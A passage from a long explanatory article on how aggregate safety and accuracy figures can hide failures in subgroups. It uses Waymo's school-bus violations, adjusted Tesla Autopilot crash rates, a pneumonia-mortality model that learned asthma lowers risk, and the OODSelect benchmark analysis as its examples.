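| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Secondary crash | 55 | 23 | −59% |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 | −82% |

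Rear-end collisions make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes. The counts include crashes regardless of fault, so they cover any in which another driver hit a stationary taxi. An earlier, peer-reviewed analysis, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), covered 56.7 million miles and also split crashes into eleven types.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers, independently compared Waymo with human drivers using about 50 million Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. According to TechSpot, Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers, counting crashes serious enough that people would normally report them. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* reports that injury crashes were 81% rarer, close to Waymo's own figure,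 but that Waymo's overall crash rate in Austin was 4% higher than that of human drivers. Austin accounts for only 8% of Waymo's miles, so a gap that small could easily be chance.

### The school-bus failures and the recall

Waymo traced the fault to a feature designed to keep its taxis out of the way of priority vehicles, including public and school buses. Its account appears in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a filing with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US vehicle safety regulator. A software release dated 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. After that, the software sometimes treated a taxi waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the taxi drove on to clear the way while the stop arm was still out.

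Waymo dates the first known case to 22 September, when a taxi slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then carried on. It traced the cause in October and installed a fix in all affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. On 2 December it decided to recall 3,067 vehicles, which did not need to visit a garage because they already had the new software. Waymo linked 12 police citations to the fault, the last on 14 November, and reported no collisions.

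School officials counted more incidents. *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), an email from NHTSA to Waymo on 24 November, cited 19 documented by the Austin school district. In one, a taxi stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street (*US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, Claims Journal, 2026). By late January 2026 the Austin count had reached 23, and Atlanta's schools had recorded nine since May 2025 (Blad, 2026, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*). Cameras on the buses filmed the Austin violations.

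The evidence that the fix failed is mixed for November and much stronger afterwards. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the Austin district told NHTSA of five incidents that happened in November after Waymo had announced the update. Some of those taxis may not have had the update yet, since the installation took until 17 November, but that delay can't explain the violations in January.

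The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) opened an investigation on 23 January. It looks for causes and makes recommendations but cannot enforce them (Lung and Carlson, 2026, *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?*). Its preliminary account of one incident, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (NTSB, 2026), describes a different failure from the one in the recall. On the morning of 12 January, an empty Waymo taxi stopped for a bus that was picking up students in Austin. It then sent a human assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the taxi drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus during the same stop, and nobody crashed.

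Correcting the software's priorities could not prevent a person from giving a wrong answer, so a tester who grouped failures by cause would count this failure as a new problem. But it belongs to the same scenario class. To show that the class is safe, Waymo would need to measure how often its taxis pass stopped buses for any reason.

On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles to determine whether the remedy had been adequate. Most of the incidents under review had occurred after November 2025. As Austin alone had documented 19 by 24 November, the total must be well above the two dozen or so reported in January, unless NHTSA is counting a different set. Waymo replied that it had greatly improved its vehicles' behaviour around school buses and had received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school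 bus safety violations* (2026). That is encouraging, but passing a stopped school bus does not always lead to a citation (the incident on 22 September did not), and the period includes the summer holidays.

### Rarity and an outcome that crash counts leave out

Waymo's taxis can have few crashes and still handle school buses badly for two separate reasons.

One reason an average can hide failures at school buses is that these encounters make up so little of the driving. Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said in January that its vehicles dealt with thousands of school-bus encounters a week. If there were 5,000, each lasting a tenth of a mile, they would cover 500 miles a week. Waymo was driving nearly four million miles a week by the spring of 2026, so the encounters would account for about 0.013% of the distance. With so small a share, the vehicles could fail at every bus and still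 have almost any overall error rate per mile.

But if rarity were the only problem, Waymo could solve it by reporting encounters with stopped school buses separately. Five thousand encounters a week is a large sample, even though it is a tiny share of the driving. If someone checked all of one week's encounters and found no illegal passes, that would show with 95% confidence that the taxis pass illegally in fewer than about 0.06% of encounters.

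The second reason is that an illegal pass that hurts nobody isn't a crash, so it adds nothing to the count of injuries, airbag deployments or serious crashes. Splitting the crash data by operating condition wouldn't help, because the row for stopped school buses would contain no crashes and the published comparison would show a 100% reduction. Even if every mile Waymo drove were past a stopped bus, the crash rate could stay at zero. The bound on a subgroup's error rate doesn't apply either, because it limits only the errors that the score counts.

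The remedy is to count the passes and divide them by the number of encounters with stopped school buses. In Santa Monica on 23 January, a child ran into the road from behind a double-parked car near her school, and a Waymo taxi hit her, causing minor injuries. Waymo said that the taxi had braked from about 17 mph to under 6, and that its model of an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14. This collision counts as an injury crash even if Waymo is right that the taxi did better than a person would have, while the Austin taxi that drove on as a student was crossing adds nothing to the crash rate.

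CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* quotes Peña's reply that none of the incidents involved a collision and that Waymo's vehicles are safer around school buses than human drivers are. The absence of collisions is weak evidence, because with none in 24 passes, the chance of a collision per pass could still be as high as 12% at the 95% confidence level. The true figure must be far lower, since human drivers in Austin illegally pass school buses thousands of times a year without causing hundreds of collisions, but this inference relies on the human record rather than Waymo's.

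His claim about human drivers is harder to assess. Peña pointed out that they had committed more than 10,000 such violations a year in Austin before the district reduced the number. Waymo's 23 in about half a school year would come to roughly 46 in a full one, or 0.5% of the human total. Waymo therefore did better per encounter only if its taxis met stopped buses more than 0.5% as often as human drivers did, and we can't tell from the violation counts whether they did. Nationally, about 32 recorded violations among thousands of encounters a week over several months would suggest that the taxis fail in fewer than one encounter in a thousand. That would support Waymo, but Peña didn't define an encounter in his statement, so the total might include passing a bus with its lights off, and some violations may have gone unrecorded.

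Infobae reports that Philip Koopman, a specialist in automated-vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that aggregate safety dashboards can serve as publicity that plays down unusual cases. Waymo's comparison is more detailed than his criticism suggests, with separate figures by city, severity and crash type. But these figures cover only crashes, so they could not include the bus violations.

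### The case for counting total harm

The best defence of aggregate crash rates is that they measure total harm, and an injury is just as bad in a common scenario as in a rare one. By Waymo's estimate, human drivers covering the same distance would have had 841 more injury crashes, including 87 more that injured pedestrians, while the known school-bus violations injured nobody. If a regulator had suspended the taxis until Waymo fixed the school-bus problem, and people had driven those miles instead, the same rates imply about three extra injury crashes per million miles. A class-by-class test that ignores this could lead to more deaths by keeping a vehicle that is safer overall off the road.

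This is a strong argument against a complete ban, but protecting children at bus stops doesn't require one. The Austin district asked Waymo to stop operating during student pickup and drop-off times, which would have given up only part of the benefit. According to the district, Waymo refused. An aggregate rate can't show whether that restriction would have been worthwhile, because that depends on the benefits and dangers of driving at those hours.

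Measuring rare and severe harm from past crashes also takes a long time. Clubic notes that Waymo has not yet driven enough miles to report deaths separately, and the serious-injury rate is based on only three crashes. Illegal passes are much more frequent than the collisions they might cause, so counting them gives an earlier warning. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk for Automated Vehicle Safety* argues against making net risk the only test, citing legal, regulatory and ethical considerations. One of these is who bears the risk, since fewer crashes at intersections do not compensate a child whom a taxi endangers at a bus stop.

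The total-harm argument also requires a fair estimate of what would have happened without the automated system. Waymo adjusts for city and road type to make this estimate fairer, and its researchers Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues (2025) have built separate human benchmarks for freeways and surface streets. Such adjustments can change the results considerably, as Tesla's Autopilot figures show.

### Tesla's Autopilot figures, adjusted for road type

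Tesla's Autopilot is a driver-assistance system that steers, brakes and accelerates while the driver supervises. From 2018, Tesla published quarterly figures for the average distance between crashes with Autopilot on and with only active safety features, such as automatic emergency braking. It counted crashes in which an airbag or other active restraint deployed. Between July 2018 and March 2021, the crash rate per mile was on average 43% lower with Autopilot than with only the active safety features.

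Drivers mostly used Autopilot on freeways, where there are fewer crashes per mile. Goodall (2023), in *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data*, estimated how much of the difference in crash rates this explained. Tesla had not published crashes by road type, so Goodall took the missing numbers from other sources.

Goodall first needed the mix of roads driven with and without Autopilot. A study by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had recorded 323,384 miles in 28 vehicles, 25 of them Teslas with Autopilot. Roads with speed limits of 55 mph or more, which Goodall treated as freeways, accounted for 93% of the Autopilot miles but 30% of the miles driven manually.

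Next, Goodall needed to know how crash rates differed by road type. In a national study that filmed about 3,500 drivers in their own cars, crashes that were severe or serious enough to report to the police were 2.01 times as frequent per mile off the freeway as on it. He assumed that this ratio also held for Teslas, with and without Autopilot.

He could then split each of Tesla's rates in two. In the second quarter of 2019, Autopilot had 30.6 crashes per 100 million miles. If its freeway rate was r, then

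0.93 × r + 0.07 × 2.01r = 30.6

which gives r = 28.6 on freeways and 57.4 on other roads. The last step was to recombine the two rates using the national mix of 28% freeway and 72% other driving. That gives about 49. The same calculation for manual driving starts from 45.7 and ends at about 46.

| Crashes per 100 million miles, April–June 2019 | Autopilot | Manual, with active safety features |
|---|---|---|
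| As Tesla reported | 30.6 | 45.7 |
| Freeways (estimated) | 28.6 | 26.8 |
| Other roads (estimated) | 57.4 | 53.8 |
| Both, in the national mix (estimated) | 49 | 46 |

Autopilot's reported crash rate was a third lower than the manual rate, but its estimated rate was higher on both types of road. This Simpson reversal is inferred from an assumed ratio, not observed in separate crash counts.

Across all eleven quarters, the adjustment shrank Autopilot's average advantage from 43% to 10%. The advantage reversed in the second and fourth quarters of 2019 and almost vanished in the first and third. The adjustment raises Autopilot's crash rate by about 59% relative to the manual rate, so Autopilot still has the lower rate only in quarters when its reported advantage was more than about 37%. Because Goodall applied one ratio to both kinds of driving, his method can't show whether Autopilot helps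 on freeways and does harm elsewhere.

The result also depends heavily on which crashes are used to calculate the ratio. Goodall used the combined category of severe and police-reportable crashes because it seemed closest to Tesla's definition. But the national study recorded 668 of those crashes per 100 million miles, over ten times the rates Tesla reported. The rate for crashes with an airbag deployment was 27, much closer to Tesla's figures, and slightly higher on freeways (29 against 26). Adjusting with the airbag ratio would leave Autopilot about 47% ahead, slightly more than before the adjustment. That ratio rests on only about nine crashes, so it is no more reliable than Goodall's. With the ratio for the study's severe crashes, the advantage would be about 15%. Road type probably explains much of the apparent benefit, but the 10% figure is far from precise.

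Even the adjusted comparison may make Autopilot look safer than it is. Drivers often switch it off to change lanes or leave a freeway, which are riskier moments, and Goodall notes that some safety features don't work in rain or snow. Tesla removed part of this bias by counting a crash as an Autopilot crash if the system had switched off less than five seconds before impact.

Goodall also adjusted for drivers' age. In a survey of 424 Tesla owners, fewer than 1% were under 25, compared with 12% of licensed American drivers, and drivers that young crash about twice as often as average. Reweighting to the national age distribution raised Tesla's crash rates by about 11% both with Autopilot and with manual driving, so it did not change the comparison between them. The adjustment would matter when comparing Teslas with other cars, but Goodall considered that comparison impossible because it was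 unclear what Tesla counted as a crash.

### A change in Tesla's comparison group

In January 2023 Tesla revised its past safety reports, dividing all driving into two categories, with and without Autopilot. Goodall (2023), in *A Note on Tesla's Revised Safety Report Crash Rates*, compared the old and new figures. For the first quarter of 2021, Tesla had originally reported 23.9 crashes per 100 million miles with Autopilot, 48.8 in manual driving with active safety features and 102.2 in manual driving without them. The revised rates were 21.6 with Autopilot and 101.6 for all other driving. Autopilot's crash rate had originally appeared 51% lower than that of manual driving with active safety features, but after the revision it appeared 79% lower than that of all other driving.

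A combined manual rate should be an average of the two old rates, weighted by miles, so Goodall worked backwards to find the weights. Even in the most evenly balanced quarter, the second of 2020, 86% of the manual miles would have to have been driven without active safety features. That is hard to believe, because automatic emergency braking turns on at the start of every drive, and an earlier study of cars brought in for servicing found that drivers had left 93% of front-crash prevention systems on. In seven of the eleven quarters, the new rate was higher than both old rates, which is impossible for a weighted average, so Tesla must also have changed which crashes or miles it counted.

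Tesla explained that it had found duplicate reports, events in which no restraint had deployed, and invalid mileage records. Goodall considered whether Tesla had defined driving with active safety features unusually or left out some data, but could not establish either. Outsiders could not check Tesla's rates because its reports omitted the crash counts and mileages behind them.

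## A pneumonia model that learned asthma lowers the risk of death

In the mid-1990s, researchers at the University of Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon University trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die. One model learned the rule that patients with asthma were less likely to die than other patients. The rule was true of the hospital records used for training, and any random test set drawn from those records would have shown the same pattern. But doctors who relied on the rule when deciding whom to send home could have endangered patients with asthma.

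### Predicting who could stay at home

Hospital care for pneumonia is expensive, and patients with mild cases are usually more comfortable at home. In *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997) wanted to identify as many patients as possible whom doctors could safely treat at home. They used the records of 14,199 adult inpatients at 78 American hospitals in 1987 and 1988. About 11% of these patients died. Each record contained 46 variables, such as age, asthma, blood pressure and chest X-ray findings. The researchers trained their models on 9,847 randomly chosen patients and tested them on the other 4,352.

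The eight models included a neural network, a set of if-then rules and logistic regression, which adds up a weighted score for each variable and converts the total into a probability. Cooper and colleagues judged each model by the death rate among the patients it predicted would survive. Among the roughly 30% of test patients a model rated safest, fewer than 1.5% died. The models' error rates were all within one percentage point of each other, and the researchers estimated they would need at least 27,000 patients to tell logistic regression apart from any of the others.

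Accuracy alone would have been a poor guide. *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) reported results for the rule-learning system on the same patients. The most accurate set of rules classified 89.9% of patients correctly, but it classified nearly everyone as low risk, including 422 of the 451 patients who died. The project's doctors wanted a death rate of about 1% among patients classified as low risk. A set of rules that achieved this classified only 45% of patients correctly, because it labeled most of the survivors high risk.

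Every patient in the database had been in hospital, so the models could learn only the risk of death with hospital care, but the doctors needed to know the risk without it. Both papers stated their assumption that a patient with a very low risk in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. Cooper and colleagues ruled out sending patients home at random to test this, because some would have been severely ill.

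### The asthma rule and the decision against the network

The two papers from the 1990s list asthma as a variable but don't mention the rule. The story comes from *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015), whose first author had worked on the original project. The researchers noticed the rule because the rule-learning system's output was in a form people could read. According to Caruana and colleagues, patients with both asthma and pneumonia usually went straight to intensive care, which was so effective that it brought their death rate below average. They give no figures to support this explanation, and the 46 variables don't include the level of care.

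If a hospital had used such a model to decide admissions, it would have been more likely to send patients with asthma home, without the care that had been keeping them alive.

The researchers reasoned that if the rule-learning system had found this pattern, the neural network must have found it too. They could have corrected the network for asthma, for example by retraining it without the asthma variable. But they couldn't read the network, so they couldn't tell what similar patterns it contained. Caruana and colleagues give the hypothetical example of pregnant women, who might also receive aggressive treatment and so appear to be at low risk. The team therefore chose logistic regression, which had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but anyone could see and change its weight on asthma.

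This choice reduced accuracy only slightly. On the 14,199 patients, logistic regression had an AUC of 0.843, and the network's was about 0.02 higher. Caruana and colleagues also mention a much wider gap, 0.86 against 0.77, on a second dataset. These figures match those in Cooper, Abraham and colleagues (2005), *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia*, which covered 2,287 patients and counted severe complications and some intensive-care admissions as well as deaths. In that study, logistic regression reached 0.829 with 800 training patients but fell to 0.774 with 1,601, possibly because of how the researchers selected its variables. A readable set of rules scored 0.851, close to the network's 0.863, so most of the gap did not come from using a model that people could understand.

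### Why a random test set could not reveal the danger

Asthma could raise the risk of death at every level of care and still appear to lower it. Suppose all the patients are equally ill when they arrive, and only asthma and the level of care affect their chances of survival.

| | Deaths among patients with asthma | Deaths among patients without asthma |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive care | 45 of 900 (5%) | 27 of 900 (3%) |
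| Ordinary ward | 20 of 100 (20%) | 972 of 8,100 (12%) |
| All patients | 65 of 1,000 (6.5%) | 999 of 9,000 (11.1%) |

Asthma raises the death rate by two thirds at each level of care. But the overall death rate is lower for patients with asthma, because 90% of them received intensive care, compared with 10% of the other patients. This kind of reversal is known as Simpson's paradox.

If a developer sets aside a random 30% of these patients for testing, the test set will contain about 300 patients with asthma, of whom about 20 died, and 2,700 others, of whom about 300 died. A model that predicts a risk of 6.5% with asthma and 11.1% without will look almost perfectly calibrated. Another random split would give much the same result, because the test patients would still have received the same care as the training patients. Cooper and colleagues repeated the split ten times for their neural network.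 Among the 30% of patients it ranked at lowest risk, the death rate averaged 0.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points. This estimate was stable across the splits, but it applied only to patients who received the same care.

If the hospital trusted the model and gave all 1,000 patients with asthma ordinary care, then going by the table, 200 would die instead of 65. Care at home could be even worse, but we couldn't tell how much worse however we divided the data, because nobody in it stayed at home. Testing the model at a second hospital would help only if that hospital treated patients with asthma differently.

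Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2023), in *Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?*, describe this as applying a model to the wrong question. The model predicted survival with the usual inpatient care, but its users wanted to know about survival at home. They fault later retellings for blaming machine learning and overlooking the assumption that the original researchers stated. *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare* (2023) describes the desired quantity slightly differently, as the risk of death if every patient received the same quality of care.

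Neither quantity is quite enough for the decision, because a doctor needs to know how much admission would reduce a patient's risk. A patient who would probably die either way may gain less from admission than one at moderate risk. In the invented table, intensive care reduces the risk by 15 percentage points for patients with asthma and 9 points for others, so patients with asthma should get priority even though their overall death rate is lower.

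### When to pool the data and when to separate them

The pooled figure of 6.5% for patients with asthma is the right one for a manager forecasting deaths under the hospital's current practice. A doctor who may change these patients' care needs the separate figures.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed a general way to choose between them, using diagrams with an arrow from each cause to its effect. To find an input's effect on an outcome, the analyst first determines how the variable that divides the data relates to both.

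If that variable is a common cause of the two, like road type in the Autopilot comparison, the separate figures are the right ones because they remove its influence.

Separating the data can be a mistake if the variable is an intermediate step between input and outcome. In Keevers's table of two treatments, B did better among both men and women, but A did better overall. The same numbers could describe a trial that assigned treatments at random and grouped patients by their blood pressure after treatment, with low blood pressure in place of "women" and high blood pressure in place of "men". In that trial, 68 of 100 patients would have low blood pressure after treatment A and only 32 after treatment B, and patients with low blood pressure would usually recover. Lowering blood pressure would be part of how A works, so comparing only patients with the same blood pressure would leave out part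 of its benefit. The decision should therefore be based on the pooled success rates, which favour A. When the data are divided by sex, it should be based on the separate rates, which favour B.

The level of care in the pneumonia case is also an intermediate step, since asthma leads doctors to choose intensive care, which lowers the risk of death. *Ethical Machine Learning in Health Care* (2020) calls the treatment policy a confounder, but treatment here is a consequence of asthma and does not cause it. The pooled figure correctly measures the total effect of having asthma under the doctors' existing habits. It is a bad guide to admissions because using it to decide who is admitted would change those habits.

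Separating patients by level of care gives the right answer in the invented table only because the patients are equally ill on arrival. In practice, doctors also send their sickest patients to intensive care. A comparison within the intensive-care unit would then be between patients admitted because of their asthma and others admitted because they were close to death, and asthma could look protective for that reason alone.

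### Berkson's paradox among admitted patients

The last comparison is an example of Berkson's paradox. In 1946 the physician and statistician Joseph Berkson showed that two conditions unrelated in the general population can appear related among hospital patients, because both affect who is hospitalized. Selecting or separating cases by a variable that two others influence can create a relation between those two variables.

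This effect could arise in the pneumonia database because it contained only inpatients. In another invented example, neither asthma nor the place of care affects survival. Half of the patients have severe pneumonia, which kills 20% of them, and the other half have mild pneumonia, which kills 2%. Doctors admit all the severe cases. They also admit all the mild cases with asthma, as a precaution, but only a fifth of the mild cases without it.

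| | Deaths among patients with asthma | Deaths among patients without asthma |
|---|---|---|
| Severe, admitted | 100 of 500 | 100 of 500 |
| Mild, admitted | 10 of 500 | 2 of 100 |
| All admitted | 110 of 1,000 (11%) | 102 of 600 (17%) |
| Mild, at home | None | 8 of 400 (2%) |
| All patients | 110 of 1,000 (11%) | 110 of 1,000 (11%) |

Patients with and without asthma die at the same rate overall, but among those admitted, asthma appears to reduce the risk of death by about a third, because the admitted patients with asthma include more mild cases.

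This is a possible alternative to Caruana and colleagues' explanation. The real models also used vital signs and laboratory results, so selection could have produced the asthma pattern only through differences in severity that those measurements missed. Sending home the mild cases with asthma would harm nobody in this example, whereas reducing their care in the earlier one would cause many deaths. The inpatient records can't show which explanation is correct.

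The 2005 study by Cooper and colleagues used data that included patients treated at home. Its network would have sent home 394 of the 686 test patients. Five of those 394 (1.3%) had a dire outcome, compared with five of the 280 patients (1.8%) whom doctors had actually treated at home. But doctors had admitted 132 of the 394 to hospital. The published counts imply that three of those 132 (2.3%) had a dire outcome despite hospital care, compared with two of the other 262 (0.8%), though the difference could easily be chance. The researchers acknowledged that they didn't know how the 132 would have fared at home.

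### Other evidence on asthma and survival

*Interpretable machine learning* (2019) retells the case and says that asthma is known to raise the risk of death from pneumonia. Caruana and colleagues claim only that the risk is much higher without hospital care. Several studies of other infections have found lower mortality among patients with asthma, so the pattern was probably not limited to one database.

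*Significant association between asthma and a lower risk of mortality*, a meta-analysis of Covid-19 patients in Spain, found that the odds of death were 22% lower with asthma (95% confidence interval 12% to 31%), and 27% lower among hospitalised patients. The similarity suggests that selection through hospital admission doesn't explain the whole difference, although even the broader group included only people with a diagnosed infection. A smaller study of severe Covid-19, *In-hospital severe COVID-19 in a philanthropic tertiary hospital setting*, also found a lower death rate with asthma, but the margin of error was wide enough that the true rate could be higher.

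In *Association between comorbid asthma and prognosis of critically ill patients*, a study of severe sepsis, patients with stable asthma died at a 35% lower rate over 28 days than patients without asthma. All the patients were already critically ill, so easier access to intensive care probably doesn't explain the difference, but Berkson's paradox might. Patients having an acute asthma attack had about four times the odds of dying in intensive care. The pneumonia database recorded asthma only as yes or no, so its average for asthma patients could have hidden a similar high-risk subgroup.

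*Additive effects of coexisting respiratory comorbidities on overall or respiratory mortality* reports a 56% higher death rate among people with asthma and pneumonia than among people without asthma in general. Because the comparison group was not limited to pneumonia patients, the figure includes the danger of pneumonia itself and does not show that asthma makes pneumonia more deadly. Lower mortality among pneumonia patients with asthma could reflect better care, milder cases or some real protection. None of these studies shows what would happen if those patients stayed at home.

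### What an interpretable model could settle

The case has become a standard example in arguments for models that people can read, and *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) still presents it that way. In a 2017 talk, Caruana said that an AUC of 0.95 on test data would not make a medical model safe to use, and that a human expert must be able to understand and edit the model before anyone uses it.

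Caruana and colleagues returned to the 14,199 patients with a model of this kind. It predicts the log odds of death, a rescaled probability, as

log odds = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + selected terms for pairs of variables

where β₀ is a constant and each f is a curve showing how one variable raises or lowers the prediction. The AUC was 0.858, higher than for logistic regression or the less readable methods they tested. The asthma term again lowered the risk, which confirms that the pattern was in the data. So did the terms for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, which the team had not noticed in the 1990s. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients also received earlier or more aggressive care, but they hadn't checked.

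A reader who looks only at the asthma term can still misjudge the model. The variables in the 1997 paper include the number of diseases a patient has, and asthma counts towards that number. For a patient whose only other illness is asthma, the asthma term therefore lowers the predicted risk of death while the disease count raises it. Setting the asthma term to zero would leave the increase from the disease count in place.

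An editor also has to decide what to replace the term with. *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022) sets it to zero, which gives patients with asthma an average risk, but notes that one could argue for a higher risk. The inpatient data can't show which value is right, and either edit would probably lower the model's score on a test using those data, because the test patients follow the original pattern. Lasko and colleagues object that such edits don't fix the main problem, since the model still predicts outcomes under inpatient care.

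A term that surprises doctors may still be right. *Expert-Augmented Machine Learning* (2019) compared clinicians' estimates of risk with the risks in intensive-care data, and treated large disagreements as signs of either a hidden confounder or a mistake by the clinicians. For example, the clinicians seemed to overestimate the danger of being over 80 for patients in otherwise fairly good condition.

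Conversely, a misleading term may look plausible. If only half of the patients with asthma in the first invented table had received intensive care, their overall death rate would have been 12.5%, slightly above the 11.1% for other patients. The term's sign would have looked right to doctors, but the model would still have badly understated the risk for patients with asthma on an ordinary ward, where 20% of them died, compared with 12% of other patients.

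Testing the decision would give better evidence. In 1997, Cooper and colleagues proposed a trial that would give a model's advice to some doctors, chosen at random, and compare their patients with those of other doctors. Their 2005 paper cites a controlled trial with 1,743 pneumonia patients in which access to a model's mortality predictions reduced the use of hospital resources without harming patients' well-being. That trial measured the effect of changing treatment, which the test sets could not do. But its result is an average, so it could hide harm to patients with asthma unless the trial reported their outcomes separately.

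## Benchmarks where more accurate models do worse on a large subset

A hospital choosing between several X-ray classifiers usually knows how each one scored on patients from the hospitals that supplied its training data, but not how it would do on the hospital's own patients. Choosing the classifier with the highest score works if the models that are most accurate in-distribution are also the most accurate out-of-distribution. There is good evidence that they usually are, but it consists of averages over whole test sets, and some of those test sets contain large subsets on which the more accurate models tend to do worse.

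### Accuracy on the line

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods to large neural networks. They tested each model on held-out cases from the source of its training data and on cases from a different source, then plotted one accuracy against the other. Both axes used the probit scale, which replaces an accuracy with the point on the standard normal curve that has that fraction of the area to its left. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 97.7% becomes about 2, so the scale stretches differences between accuracies near 100%.

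On this scale, the models fell close to a rising straight line. The line had an R squared of 0.997 for 1,060 classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small everyday photographs, and tested on a newly collected version of its test set. For satellite images from later years, the R squared was 0.984. Models were less accurate on the new data but mostly kept their order. Changing the settings, training for longer or adding more training data moved a model along the line.

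The clearest exception was Camelyon17, a test of detecting tumour in tissue images from breast-cancer patients. Among models with 95% accuracy at the hospitals used for training, accuracy at a new hospital ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%.

If models gained much of their accuracy from spurious correlations, those with the highest in-distribution accuracy should often have had the lowest out-of-distribution accuracy, and the line should have sloped downwards. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* that researchers have therefore often taken the rising line to mean that harmful spurious correlations are rare in practice. Miller and colleagues were more cautious and left open whether raising in-distribution accuracy was the best way to raise out-of-distribution accuracy.

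### How OODSelect searches for a falling line

Salaudeen and colleagues looked for subsets of out-of-distribution test sets on which models with higher in-distribution accuracy do worse. Their method, OODSelect, doesn't need labels for operating conditions, unlike most ways of finding weak subgroups.

The first step is to train between 710 and 4,200 models on the same in-distribution data, varying the architecture, starting weights and training settings. Each model's accuracy is measured on held-out in-distribution cases, and then every model is run on every out-of-distribution case. The out-of-distribution results form a matrix Z with a row for each model and a column for each case, where Z_ij is 1 if model i classifies case j correctly and 0 otherwise.

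A selection vector s has one entry for each case, which is 1 if the case is in the subset and 0 if it isn't. Model i's accuracy on the subset is then

a_i(s) = (Z_i1·s_1 + Z_i2·s_2 + …) / (s_1 + s_2 + …)

The researchers convert these accuracies and the in-distribution ones to the probit scale and calculate r(s), the Pearson correlation between them across models. The correlation is 1 if the models lie exactly on a rising line and −1 if exactly on a falling one.

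The aim is to find the subset of a given size with the lowest correlation. Nobody could try them all, since even 100 cases have about 10³⁰ subsets. The researchers instead let each entry of s take any value between 0 and 1, and adjust the entries step by step to minimise

r(s) + λ·(S − (s_1 + s_2 + …))²

where S is the number of cases they want and λ sets how heavily a departure from that number counts. Without this penalty, the search could settle on a handful of cases. They repeat it for sizes from ten cases up to nearly the whole test set.

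Such a search could also select cases because of chance results from particular models. To guard against this, the researchers divide the models at random. They use 60% to choose the cases, 20% to decide between versions of the selection, and the remaining 20% to calculate the published correlations.

### Results on seven test sets

Salaudeen and colleagues count a correlation between −0.3 and 0.3 as weak. The table gives the largest subset they found with a correlation of −0.3 or lower. Its last column uses only the models' rank order, so a few models with extreme accuracies can't dominate it.

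| Out-of-distribution test set | Cases | Correlation on all cases | Largest subset with a falling line | Correlation on the subset | Rank correlation on the subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 0.85 | 55,000 (77%) | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| Online comments, toxic or not | 52,823 | 0.98 | 25,000 (47%) | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Tissue images, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 0.99 | 35,000 (27%) | −0.54 | −0.28 |
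| Tissue images, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 0.80 | 60,000 (41%) | −0.62 | +0.28 |
| Wildlife photographs | 6,122 | 0.89 | 1,500 (25%) | −0.40 | −0.54 |
| Everyday photographs (VLCS) | 2,656 | 0.95 | 800 (30%) | −0.33 | −0.43 |
| Sketches of objects (PACS) | 3,929 | 0.81 | 250 (6%) | −0.30 | +0.35 |

The chest X-ray models were trained on four public collections to detect whether an image showed any abnormality, then tested on a fifth. In the paper's main plot, the correlation is 0.86 on all the cases and −0.60 on the subset of 55,000. The −0.46 in the table comes from the paper's appendix, which gives a standard error of 0.14, so the exact strength is uncertain. The correlation is much more strongly negative on smaller subsets, reaching −0.99 at 30,000 cases. For the wildlife photographs, which came from a camera at a new location, the correlation is −0.77 on a subset of 1,000.

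The PACS result is very weak evidence because the subset is small, the standard error is 0.17 and the rank correlation is positive. Salaudeen and colleagues accept that a selection this small may be uninformative. They also conclude that using rank correlations doesn't change their findings. This is true for the chest X-rays, comments, wildlife and everyday photographs, but not for hospital 5, where the rank correlation was positive for most subset sizes. A minority of models with unusual accuracies probably produced the negative Pearson correlation there.

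### A falling subset inside a rising total

The pattern resembles a Simpson reversal but is not a strict one, because only one part of the data runs against the total. In an invented example, a test set has 100 cases and two models:

| | Less accurate model | More accurate model |
|---|---|---|
| Subset of 75 cases | 80% | 76% |
| Other 25 cases | 40% | 80% |
| All 100 cases | 70% | 77% |

The more accurate model loses 4 points on three quarters of the cases and gains 40 on the rest, so it is 7 points ahead overall. In a strict reversal, it would do worse on both parts and still be ahead overall, which is impossible here because both models are tested on the same cases. The same holds for a correlation across many models, apart from slight distortions from the probit scale. If more accurate models tend to do worse on 77% of the chest X-rays, they must tend to do better on the other 23%, with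 a trend line more than three times as steep.

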